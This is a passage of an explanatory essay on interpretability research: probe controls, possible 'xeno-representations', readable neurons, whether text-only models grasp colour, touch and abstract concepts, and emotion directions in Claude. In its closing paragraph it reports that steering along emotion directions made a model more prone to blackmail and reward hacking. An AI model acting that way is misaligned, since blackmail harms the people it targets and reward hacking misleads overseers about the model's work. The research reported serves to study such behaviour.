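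The best-known check for probes is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. To check a heaviness probe, a researcher would flip a coin for each noun, so that "anvil" and "feather" might both be heads and "brick" tails, then train a second probe to predict heads or tails in new sentences about the same nouns. The network has no representation of the coin flips, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each noun's result. If the probes score 94% on heaviness and 60% on the coin flips, the network probably supplied much of the information about heaviness. Scores of 94% and 92% would suggest that this kind of probe can learn almost any labels.

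For SAEs, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. The usual summary scores often don't distinguish features the network learned from features that appear without training. This may be because text already has much structure, which random layers pass on. A feature may respond to the word "anvil", for example, only because the same word went in each time. Random layers may also create or amplify such structure themselves.

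Causal tests can fail in a similar way. Suppose a researcher guesses that a network estimates an object's mass by multiplying its volume by its density. They look for a map from the activations to the steps of this calculation, swap in the supposed density from another sentence, and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network will pass this test for almost any algorithm, because the map itself carries out the algorithm. On one language task, they found maps that passed perfectly even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple maps, but they then assume that networks store concepts in simple ways.

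These checks are good at showing that a concept is absent from the network, but much worse at showing that a concept has the wrong name. A mislabeled probe that had really learned "made of metal" would still beat the coin flips and still do better on the trained network than on a random one.

### Distinctions that people can and cannot interpret

Pierucci and colleagues use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and X is the rest, which they call xeno-representations. The scheme leaves out human concepts that the model doesn't represent.

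So far, researchers have found mostly familiar concepts, such as sentiment, refusal and truthfulness. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no signs of alien life, because a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They suspect that researchers find familiar concepts because their methods mostly search for human ones. But they also expect H to be large, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from and judged many of the models' answers. Counting the familiar concepts found so far cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

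The size of X also depends on whether H covers only available concepts, which people already have, or also attainable ones, which they could learn. In 1800 nobody had the concept of a gene, but people could have learned it. If a network trained on breeding records had somehow represented genes then, that representation would have been in X under the first meaning and in H under the second. *Xeno-Interpretability* seems to use both meanings, since it defines H by the concepts "available to human interpreters" but also describes its subject as concepts that humans are "themselves incapable of representing".

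Its first hypothetical example, the "echoid," fits neither meaning. An echoid is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. It would be strange for a model to track this, but anyone who knows what words and letters are can understand it without learning a new concept.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions people could give of them. A state of a network is the list of its activations at some point in its computation. A property is any set of states, and a state has the property if it belongs to the set. With N possible states there are 2^N properties, because each state can be in a given set or not.

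A layer with three activations, each of which can have four values, has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states and therefore 2^64 properties, or about 18 billion billion. There are only about 4 billion billion strings of up to 13 letters and spaces, so most of the properties have no description that short. In a real network, the numbers are far larger.

If activations can vary continuously, the conclusion is stronger. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, with the shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every subset of an infinite set, so some properties have no finite description of any length. But real computers store numbers with limited precision, so they have only finitely many states. Anyone could in principle describe a property of those states by listing the ones that have it, though the list might be too long to be useful.

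The mathematics is correct, but it applies to any complicated system, including the human brain. Ten light switches have 1,024 settings and about 10^308 sets of settings, and nobody could describe more than a tiny fraction of those sets. An electrician can still understand the switches completely, because almost none of the sets matter. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties in their argument are arbitrary and that a model need not use them. As they say, whether M contains anything people cannot interpret is a question for experiments.

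Another problem is that the argument counts descriptions of any kind, including ones that give no understanding. "The states in which feature 4,012 exceeds 0.3" is a finite description even if nobody knows what feature 4,012 represents. If researchers can find a pattern by following a written procedure, the procedure itself is such a description, so any xeno-representation they found would have a finite description. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a model uses distinctions people can't interpret.

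### A test for distinctions without labels

Pierucci and colleagues also propose an experimental test, which does not depend on the counting argument. A candidate for X would have to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find it again and again across different inputs.
- Changing it has a specific, repeatable effect on what the model does.
- Attempts to say what it represents give weak or unstable results, even though the pattern itself stays the same.

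To test the second condition, researchers should compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, because any big enough change might disrupt the model. They should also choose the outcome in advance and test it on fresh data. The outcome can be odd, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". Pierucci and colleagues have not reported finding a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical.

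The third condition is the hardest to apply, because a failed attempt at labelling may only reflect poor tools or too little time spent on the problem. The recent history of research on single neurons suggests that this is a serious worry.

### The neurons that became readable

A neuron in a language model produces a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total, called the residual stream, which the layers pass along. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons one at a time. When Anthropic (2023) turned to SAEs, it explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model from 2023, raters could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. Many neurons would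 have been candidates for X by the third condition alone.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable after all. Taking positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Some of the change since 2023 comes from newer models, and some comes from better tools. For example, one neuron responded to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated jobs. An earlier tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

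A readable description of a neuron could still be spurious. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), therefore tested whether such descriptions made correct predictions. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

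In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the running total as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron was active for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases. The result covers less than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

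Cammarata and Tigges et al. both acknowledge that what counts as one job is partly up to the researcher. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Probably nobody had a concept that covered exactly these three things, but anyone can follow how one led to the next. The neuron's distinction would fall in X if H included only the concepts people already had, but it is easy to learn.

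The findings make it unlikely that most single neurons represent things people cannot understand. They are much weaker evidence about patterns across many neurons. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. A model could draw an unfamiliar distinction by combining hundreds of readable neurons, just as a person can understand every word of a long contract and still miss what it commits them to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, adds that models may pack extra features into the residual stream even if they do not pack them into neurons.

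Methods that use neurons also depend partly on the researcher's categories. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a probe. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method didn't need labelled examples, but someone still had to decide to look for harmfulness and pick neurons that seemed to match it.

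### When known concepts contradict each other

A missing concept may also show up as a contradiction between concepts that people already have. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects that getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a diver who heads straight down gets closer to both. The person cannot make sense of this because they have no concept of depth below the surface of a round Earth.

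To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues train one model to use only the known concepts and run an SAE on the same activations to find other features. They give each pair a similarity score between −1 and 1. Two known concepts and an SAE feature are "frustrated" if the score between the concepts, Z, has a different sign from the product of their scores with the feature, S₁ × S₂. In the diver's case, Z is negative because the two distances usually move in opposite directions. Depth shortens both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive.

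The similarity scores give more weight to differences that affect a prediction the researchers care about, such as whether treasure lies within a certain distance. Parisini and colleagues simulated 50 flat worlds and 50 round ones, and found more frustration in the round ones. Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two.

Unlike waiting for labels to fail, this approach can indicate that a list of concepts is incomplete before anyone has a name for what is missing. But the missing concept may be ordinary. If three parties compete for a fixed number of votes, each party's share tends to fall when another's rises. All three similarities are then negative, so a researcher who tracked only two of the parties would find that the third was frustrating. In tests on language and vision tasks, Parisini and colleagues brought human and machine concepts into closer agreement by adding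 the missing concept to the model. This requires someone to label examples of the concept, so it works only for concepts that people can learn to recognise.

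## Colour, touch and movement in models trained on text

Philosophers often use colour as an example of a concept that depends on human senses, because how colours resemble one another depends on our eyes as well as on light. Red light has the longest wavelengths we can see and violet light the shortest. Yet violet looks slightly reddish, while green, which lies between them, does not. A mixture of red and green light can also look the same as pure yellow light, because most people's eyes have only three types of colour-detecting cell, and the mixture can affect all three just as pure yellow does. An animal with different cells might tell the two apart. Investigators without eyes could measure all the wavelengths, but they could not learn from the measurements alone that violet looks similar to red or that the two yellows look the same to us.

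A model trained only on text has had no visual input. But people write about sunsets fading from orange to red and about ties that clash with shirts, so a model might learn from their writing which colours look alike. To test this, researchers compare how similar colours are in the model with how similar they look to people.

### A comparison with three colours

CIELAB is a standard system that gives each colour three coordinates: one for lightness, one that runs from green to red, and one that runs from blue to yellow. Its designers chose them so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. On a computer screen, pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and blue at (32, 79, −108). Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances (researchers often use a more accurate formula, but the idea is the same):

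red to orange: √(22² + 56² + 12²) ≈ 61

red to blue: √(21² + 1² + 175²) ≈ 176

orange to blue: √(43² + 55² + 187²) ≈ 200

Suppose a language model's activations for the same three pairs of words are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 apart. The units differ, but both lists put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. Another model might have learned mostly from writing about flags and politics, where "red" often appears near "blue". If it put red and blue 0.2 apart, red and orange 0.4, and orange and blue 0.6, the correlation would be 0.5. Three colours are too few for a real test, because a model that ordered the pairs at random would get a perfect score one time in six.

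Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the similarities between 18 colour words in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with those in CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect human perception. The match was modest but better than chance. Warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. The match also depended partly on how people use each word, such as how often it appears in set phrases.

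### Matching colours without their names

A model that kept all the reds far from all the blues would score fairly well on correlation even if it mixed up the shades within each group. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They removed the labels and checked whether they could match the colours using only the distances between them.

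This is possible even with three colours. In CIELAB, orange belongs to both the closest pair and the most distant pair, and no other colour does. The same is true in the first model above, so someone could pick out orange there without seeing its name. With more colours, a computer has to search for the best match. It rescales both sets so that the largest distance is 1, then adds up the squared differences between corresponding distances:

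correct match: (0.31 − 0.33)² + (0.88 − 0.83)² + (1 − 1)² ≈ 0.003

red and orange swapped: (0.31 − 0.33)² + (0.88 − 1)² + (1 − 0.83)² ≈ 0.044

The correct match has the lower total, so the search would choose it.

Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours. People had looked at pairs of these colours and rated how different they were on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same scale but received only hex codes, such as #9B081A for a dark red, which specify how much red, green and blue a screen should show. The table compares each system with 426 people who had typical colour vision. Random matching would get about one colour right.

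| | Rank correlation | Correct matches out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Amounts of red, green and blue in the codes | 0.60 | 5 |
| 257 people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4 could not have done so well just by calculating CIELAB distances from the codes, because CIELAB matched only four colours. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so its score does not show what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3.5 is a better test of that, and it matched far fewer colours, though many of its errors were near misses. GPT-4 was also more capable in general, so comparing the two models can't show how much the images helped.

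In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) repeatedly drew two groups of 128 people with typical vision and matched the groups with each other. On average, only 51% of the colours matched exactly, although the right colour was among the five best candidates 94% of the time. Each person had rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so averages over small groups were noisy. The 85 matches therefore do not make GPT-4 a better judge of human colour than humans are.

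### Colour inside the network

Kawakita and colleagues had GPT-4's answers but not its activations. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined the activations of several smaller open-weight models. They gave each model short phrases containing colours' hex codes, recorded the activations at every layer and compared the distances between them with people's judgements. The colours formed a ring much like a colour wheel somewhat before the middle layers, but the ring broke up in later layers. Musical notes, given as frequencies, formed an arc from low to high. Tastes were arranged roughly as they are for people, though the finer similarities were less accurate. Singh and Chopra treat this as evidence that models organise colours, notes and tastes somewhat as people do, but not as evidence of human-like perception.

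Hex codes make the task easier, because similar colours often have similar codes. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used thousands of names that people had given to colours in several languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with CIELAB, most scores were between 0 and 0.2. Scores were highest in the early layers and usually fell by about 80% by the last layer. Names with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored three to four times as high as names without one, such as "dull teal". The models' arrangements of colours in different languages matched each other better than they matched CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how languages describe colour rather than how colours look.

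That conclusion seems too strong. Some of the names, such as the French "petite amie" ("girlfriend"), are so fanciful that a sighted person could not guess the colour. A model's activations for "shark skin" also represent sharks, which makes them less similar to its activations for the names of other greys. A probe on one model distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, so the activations contained some information about colour, even if it was a small part of what they represented.

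Pictures may bring models closer to human judgements. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, was the closest.

### Touch, taste and movement

Many concepts involve more than one sense. People know a flower by its smell and texture as well as its colour, and a hammer partly by swinging it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, using two existing sets of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven scales not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses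 (vision, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through movements of five parts of the body.

The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

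For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. They found no clear shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 produced all six of the sensory and movement results with no clear shortfall.

Xu and colleagues also combined the scales to see which words each model treated as alike. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. Agreement with people was again highest on the non-sensory scales. For OpenAI's models, it was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales, then about 0.2 lower again on movement. For Google's models, it was about 0.24 lower on the sensory scales and, within the margin of error, no lower on movement than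 on the senses. People may write less about movement. Recipes often include whisking eggs, for example, but rarely describe how the shoulder moves. Xu and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

The models trained on images did better, especially on scales related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations with people's vision ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In the final version, how closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. But training on images cannot explain all of the improvement. People's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their vision ratings, yet GPT-4 agreed with individual people about taste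 roughly as well as they agreed with one another, and GPT-3.5 did far worse.

There is little evidence on newer models. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in late 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images. Its similarities among words correlated with people's at only 0.192, and its vision ratings had a slight negative correlation with people's, at −0.08. Further training on people's ratings of English words raised the overall correlation to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the match on English movement ratings, from 0.105 to 0.345. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

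The extra training gave GPT-4o-mini no new senses, so its original low score did not show that it needed a body to do better. The task asks what people experience, which someone can know without having the experience. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people, all Dutch speakers. They also asked what "people" experience, because they expected blind participants to answer zero for vision if asked about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average vision rating for 100 nouns was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 against 2.74. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people can learn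 which things others know by sight without seeing them.

### Whether the structure is enough

A text-only model that matched all 93 colours might have the human concept of red, or only a good description of how red relates to other colours. A spreadsheet of people's average ratings would also match all 93, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet has concepts. This shows that a thinker must be able to use these relations. A model may meet that requirement, because it can reason with them. For example, it could work out that a guest who confuses red with brown should not be the one to check whether the steak is done.

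The inverted spectrum is a harder problem. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both people would call the violet "violet" and the marigold "yellow", so they would never discover the difference. If a person's colours could be swapped in this way without changing the similarities between them, those similarities cannot determine what red looks like.

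However, swapping the colours someone sees would probably change how similar some colours look to them. Human colours are not related in a perfectly regular way. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw the two swapped should find "blue" more like white than other people do. Matching colours without labels works only because of such irregularities. If red, orange and blue were all equally far apart, every way of matching them would fit equally well. The success of this matching is evidence that most simple swaps among our own colours would show up in people's judgements. It does not rule out a person whose experiences are unlike any of ours but related to each other in the same way, or a system with the same structure and no experience. In their study of people, Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for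 having the same experiences.

Jackson's Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room, could memorise all the distances between colours before she left. A text-only model knows at best what she would know at that point. If someone showed her a single red patch after she left, she still couldn't name its colour. But if she saw all 93 patches, she could judge how similar they were, compare her judgements with the memorised distances, and in principle work out which patch was red. So the distances would tell her a lot about the colours she was going to see, but she would have to see the colours before she could use the distances to identify them.

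Colour-blind people show that having the concept doesn't require a matching structure either. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, about 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness, and they may confuse red with brown or pink with grey. In the matching test, colour-blind people's judgements were much less similar to those of people with typical vision than GPT-4's were. If having the human concept of red meant having the typical structure, GPT-4 would have the concept and millions of people who talk about red every day would not. It seems better to treat the structure as part of what most people know about red, and this knowledge can differ between people who share the concept.

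In *Statistical or embodied*, Ethan Nadler and colleagues asked people and GPT models which colours they associated with abstract ideas and unfamiliar words, and what various colour metaphors meant. Colour-blind people's associations were very similar to those of people with typical vision. Stanford University (2025) reports that the two groups had more in common with each other than with GPT-3.5, and takes this to suggest that even limited experience of colour matters. USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, adds that ChatGPT had more trouble than people with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". But colour-blind people also have bodies and experience of situations such as meetings, and GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak model, so limited colour vision may not explain the difference.

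People who have never seen colour provide a better comparison. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reports that many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about what gives things their colours. Speed and colleagues review evidence that blind children start using colour words at about the same age as sighted children, and understand that objects can have colours but events cannot. There are also differences between blind and sighted people. In one study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

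Most of us would say that a blind person who knows all this has a concept of red. If so, having the concept doesn't require seeing red or recognising it by sight, and a model's lack of eyes doesn't rule out its having the concept. This doesn't show that a model has it, since blind people have other senses and learn about colour by talking with people who share their surroundings. Someone who believes in phenomenal concepts will say that sighted people have a further concept of red, which neither a blind person nor a text-only model can have.

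The similarities among colours depend on human eyes, but a thinker without eyes can learn them, just as anyone can read a floor plan that shows what Alice sees. These similarities are close to what Nagel hoped an objective phenomenology could convey. A text-only model could have the whole concept of red if the concept consists only of these similarities and facts about blood, tomatoes and stop signs. If the concept also includes how red looks, the model could have only part of it, however many colours it matched.

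## Abstract nouns and emotions

Words such as "justice", "theory" and "availability" don't refer to anything that a particular sense detects, so a model that learned from text might seem to be at less of a disadvantage with them than with "red". In the rating studies of touch, taste and movement, models' ratings were closest to people's on the scales unrelated to the senses. But some psychologists think that people understand abstract words through experience too. On their view, a person makes sense of "art" by drawing on experiences such as a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, and these are part of what the word means to that person.

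### Listing what comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tests whether language models draw on the same kinds of things as people do, by giving 21 models two tasks that psychologists designed for human participants.

The first comes from a 2018 study of abstract German nouns. Participants saw a noun and listed four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The models' instructions give the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". These answers happen to illustrate the researchers' four categories. "Hug" is sensorimotor, because people can see and feel a hug. "Friends" is social, and "joy" is an internal state. "Sun" is a verbal association, a word that people connect with sympathy but that doesn't describe it.

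Each model answered ten times for each of 293 nouns, translated into English, to match the ten people who answered for each noun in the original study. Another model sorted the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 67% of a sample, about as often as two human labellers agreed with each other.

This gives every noun a profile, such as 30% sensorimotor, 20% internal, 10% social and 40% verbal. For each category, the researchers correlated a model's percentages with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. Comparing only the overall percentages would miss differences between individual nouns. For example, people's answers might be sensorimotor 50% of the time for "art", 30% for "justice" and 10% for "theory", while a model's might be 10%, 50% and 30%. Both average 30%, but the correlation is −0.5 because the model gives sensorimotor answers most often for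 different nouns than people do.

| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimate for two groups of people) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored highest, at about 0.38. Larger models did not reliably do better. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters, 0.29 with 12 billion and 0.20 with 27 billion. Although the models came from several companies, they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

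Averaging does not explain the gap, even though the human figure of 0.97 compares the averages of two groups and any one person would match the average less well. Ten sets of answers from one model form about as stable a profile as ten people's answers do, and pooling the answers of all 21 models still gave a correlation of only 0.39.

In the second task, participants gave five clues that would help a partner guess a word. The researchers used a different set of categories, and the best model scored 0.37 on 235 abstract words, against 0.92 for people. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, and people again scored 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but these scores show a gap for both kinds of word, with a wider one for abstract words.

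They also describe the models as relying too heavily on word associations. That claim is less certain than the numbers, because the "verbal" category includes abstract descriptions as well as loose associations. "Equality" would presumably count as verbal for "justice", although it partly describes justice. This problem doesn't affect the finding on internal states, such as feelings and motives, which people mentioned at least twice as often as the three models in the table did.

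### Asking directly

The models did much better when asked about these dimensions directly. In a third task, also from an earlier study of people, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales by how much they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Size did help on this task, mostly because the larger models were better at rating sensory qualities.

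On the 93 nouns that appeared in both the rating task and the first listing task, the models reached on average 78% of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 32% when they listed properties. Comparing the same nouns controls for the concrete nouns in the rating task, which might have made it easier.

Chlapanis and colleagues then used SAEs to look for the same dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models. They collected 425 nouns, most of which people strongly associate with the senses, internal states or social life. They had another model write ten riddles for each noun. One riddle for "surprise" described friends who jump out of the dark on your birthday. They recorded which features were active just before the missing noun, and kept those that responded to at least five nouns from one category.

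Next, they measured the activations of these features just before the model listed properties for a word, and compared them with people's ratings of that word. For most scales, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but with hundreds of words, chance alone is very unlikely to produce values this high.

Steering also had the expected effects. Holding a "social" feature at a high value raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and doing the same with an "internal" feature raised the share of internal states by 9.4 points. Sensory and movement features had smaller effects, about 5 points each. The labels are approximate, since some features also responded to words outside their category, and one of the best sensory features seemed to detect mainly food.

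So, at least in these two models, information about how words relate to feelings and social life is present when they write their lists, but it affects the lists less than it would affect a person's.

Theories of grounded cognition hold that feelings are part of what "justice" means. If so, the model, which rarely associates justice with feelings, may have an incomplete concept of it. Otherwise, the model may have the same concept as people and differ only in what it associates with justice, much as the plumber and the chemist differ in what they know about water.

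### Whether chat training explains the gap

Training a model to be a helpful assistant could lead it to treat the task as a request for correct information, and so to list "law" and "court" for "justice". The training might also teach it to avoid talking as if it had feelings.

Changing the instructions made only a modest difference. When Chlapanis and colleagues told three models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.30, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Telling the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the concept, such as justice, lowered all three scores. Asking for eight or twelve properties instead of four didn't get the models to list the missing feelings either.

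A more direct test compares chat models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so both versions received three worked examples to continue. The base version of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 and the chat version 0.37. For Qwen3 8B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.36. Internal states also appeared more often in both base models' answers (23–24%) than in the chat models' answers (17–18%).

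The limit of 0.38 therefore applies only to models with chat training, which seems to account for some of the gap. But most of the gap remained in the base models, which gave at least as many verbal associations as the chat versions. The examples may also have influenced the result. When the researchers chose examples that emphasised one category, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points. Both models were small, and companies have not released base versions of the frontier models in the study.

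### Human-like structure from predicting words

Base models look much more like people when researchers examine their activations instead of their answers. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied ratings of touch and taste, gave models a reverse dictionary task. They showed a model some descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply "moon". They treated the activations from the new description as the model's representation of the moon. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

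With 24 examples to learn from, the base model LLaMA 3 70B gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers then compared its representations with several kinds of human judgement:

- *Similarity.* People had rated how similar the words in various pairs were. The model's similarities correlated with the ratings at up to 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.
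- *Position on a scale.* A cheetah ranks near the top of the animals for speed but nearer the middle for size. Across 52 such combinations of a category and a feature, the typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.
- *The odd one out.* People had seen pictures of three objects and picked the one that didn't belong. The representations predicted their choice 52% of the time, where guessing would give 33% and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

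Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, reached a similar result with a different method. For each concept, they found the neurons whose activation helps distinguish sentences about it from other sentences. To measure how alike "cat" and "dog" are, they divided the number of neurons the two concepts share by the number that belong to at least one. If each had 100 neurons and they shared 50, the score would be 50/150, or about 0.33. In the largest base model they tested, these scores correlated with human similarity judgements at 0.79, close to the correlation of 0.84 between people's judgements. The model also grouped concepts under broader ones. Of the neurons that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" had in common, 42% also belonged to "animal", compared with under 9% in control comparisons.

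These results look so different from the grounding gap partly because the studies tested different things. Xu and colleagues used base models and mostly concrete objects, and they list abstract concepts as a subject for future work. But this can't fully explain the difference, because in *The Grounding Gap* base models also fell well short of people, and so did chat models' clues for concrete words.

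The rest of the explanation is probably that a model can relate concepts to one another much as people do and still list different properties for them. In the same way, two people might agree that justice is more like mercy than like gravity, though "justice" makes one of them think of courtrooms and the other of being cheated at cards. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's lists might differ from people's because language models write one token at a time and, in ordinary writing, do not necessarily draw on the representations that the reverse dictionary brings out. The Gemma features fit this suggestion, since they tracked people's ratings better than the lists did.

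### Directions for emotions

The clearest evidence that models represent internal states comes from work on emotion words. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They make claims only about what these representations stand for, not about whether the model feels anything.

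The researchers first had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. In each story a character has the emotion, but the text never names it. The researchers recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged them from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average for all emotions from the average for each one to get that emotion's direction. If stories about fear averaged (2.0, 0.5, 3.0) and all the stories averaged (1.0, 0.5, 2.5), the direction for fear would be (1.0, 0, 0.5). Finally, they removed from each direction the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues, so that it would not pick up irrelevant features of the text.

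The similarities among the directions were much like those people see among emotions. The directions differed most along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which accounted for about 27% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, or valence. The next largest difference accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how calm or worked up someone is.

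Steering showed that the model uses these directions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that steering along them changed the model's preferences and made misaligned behaviour more common, including blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

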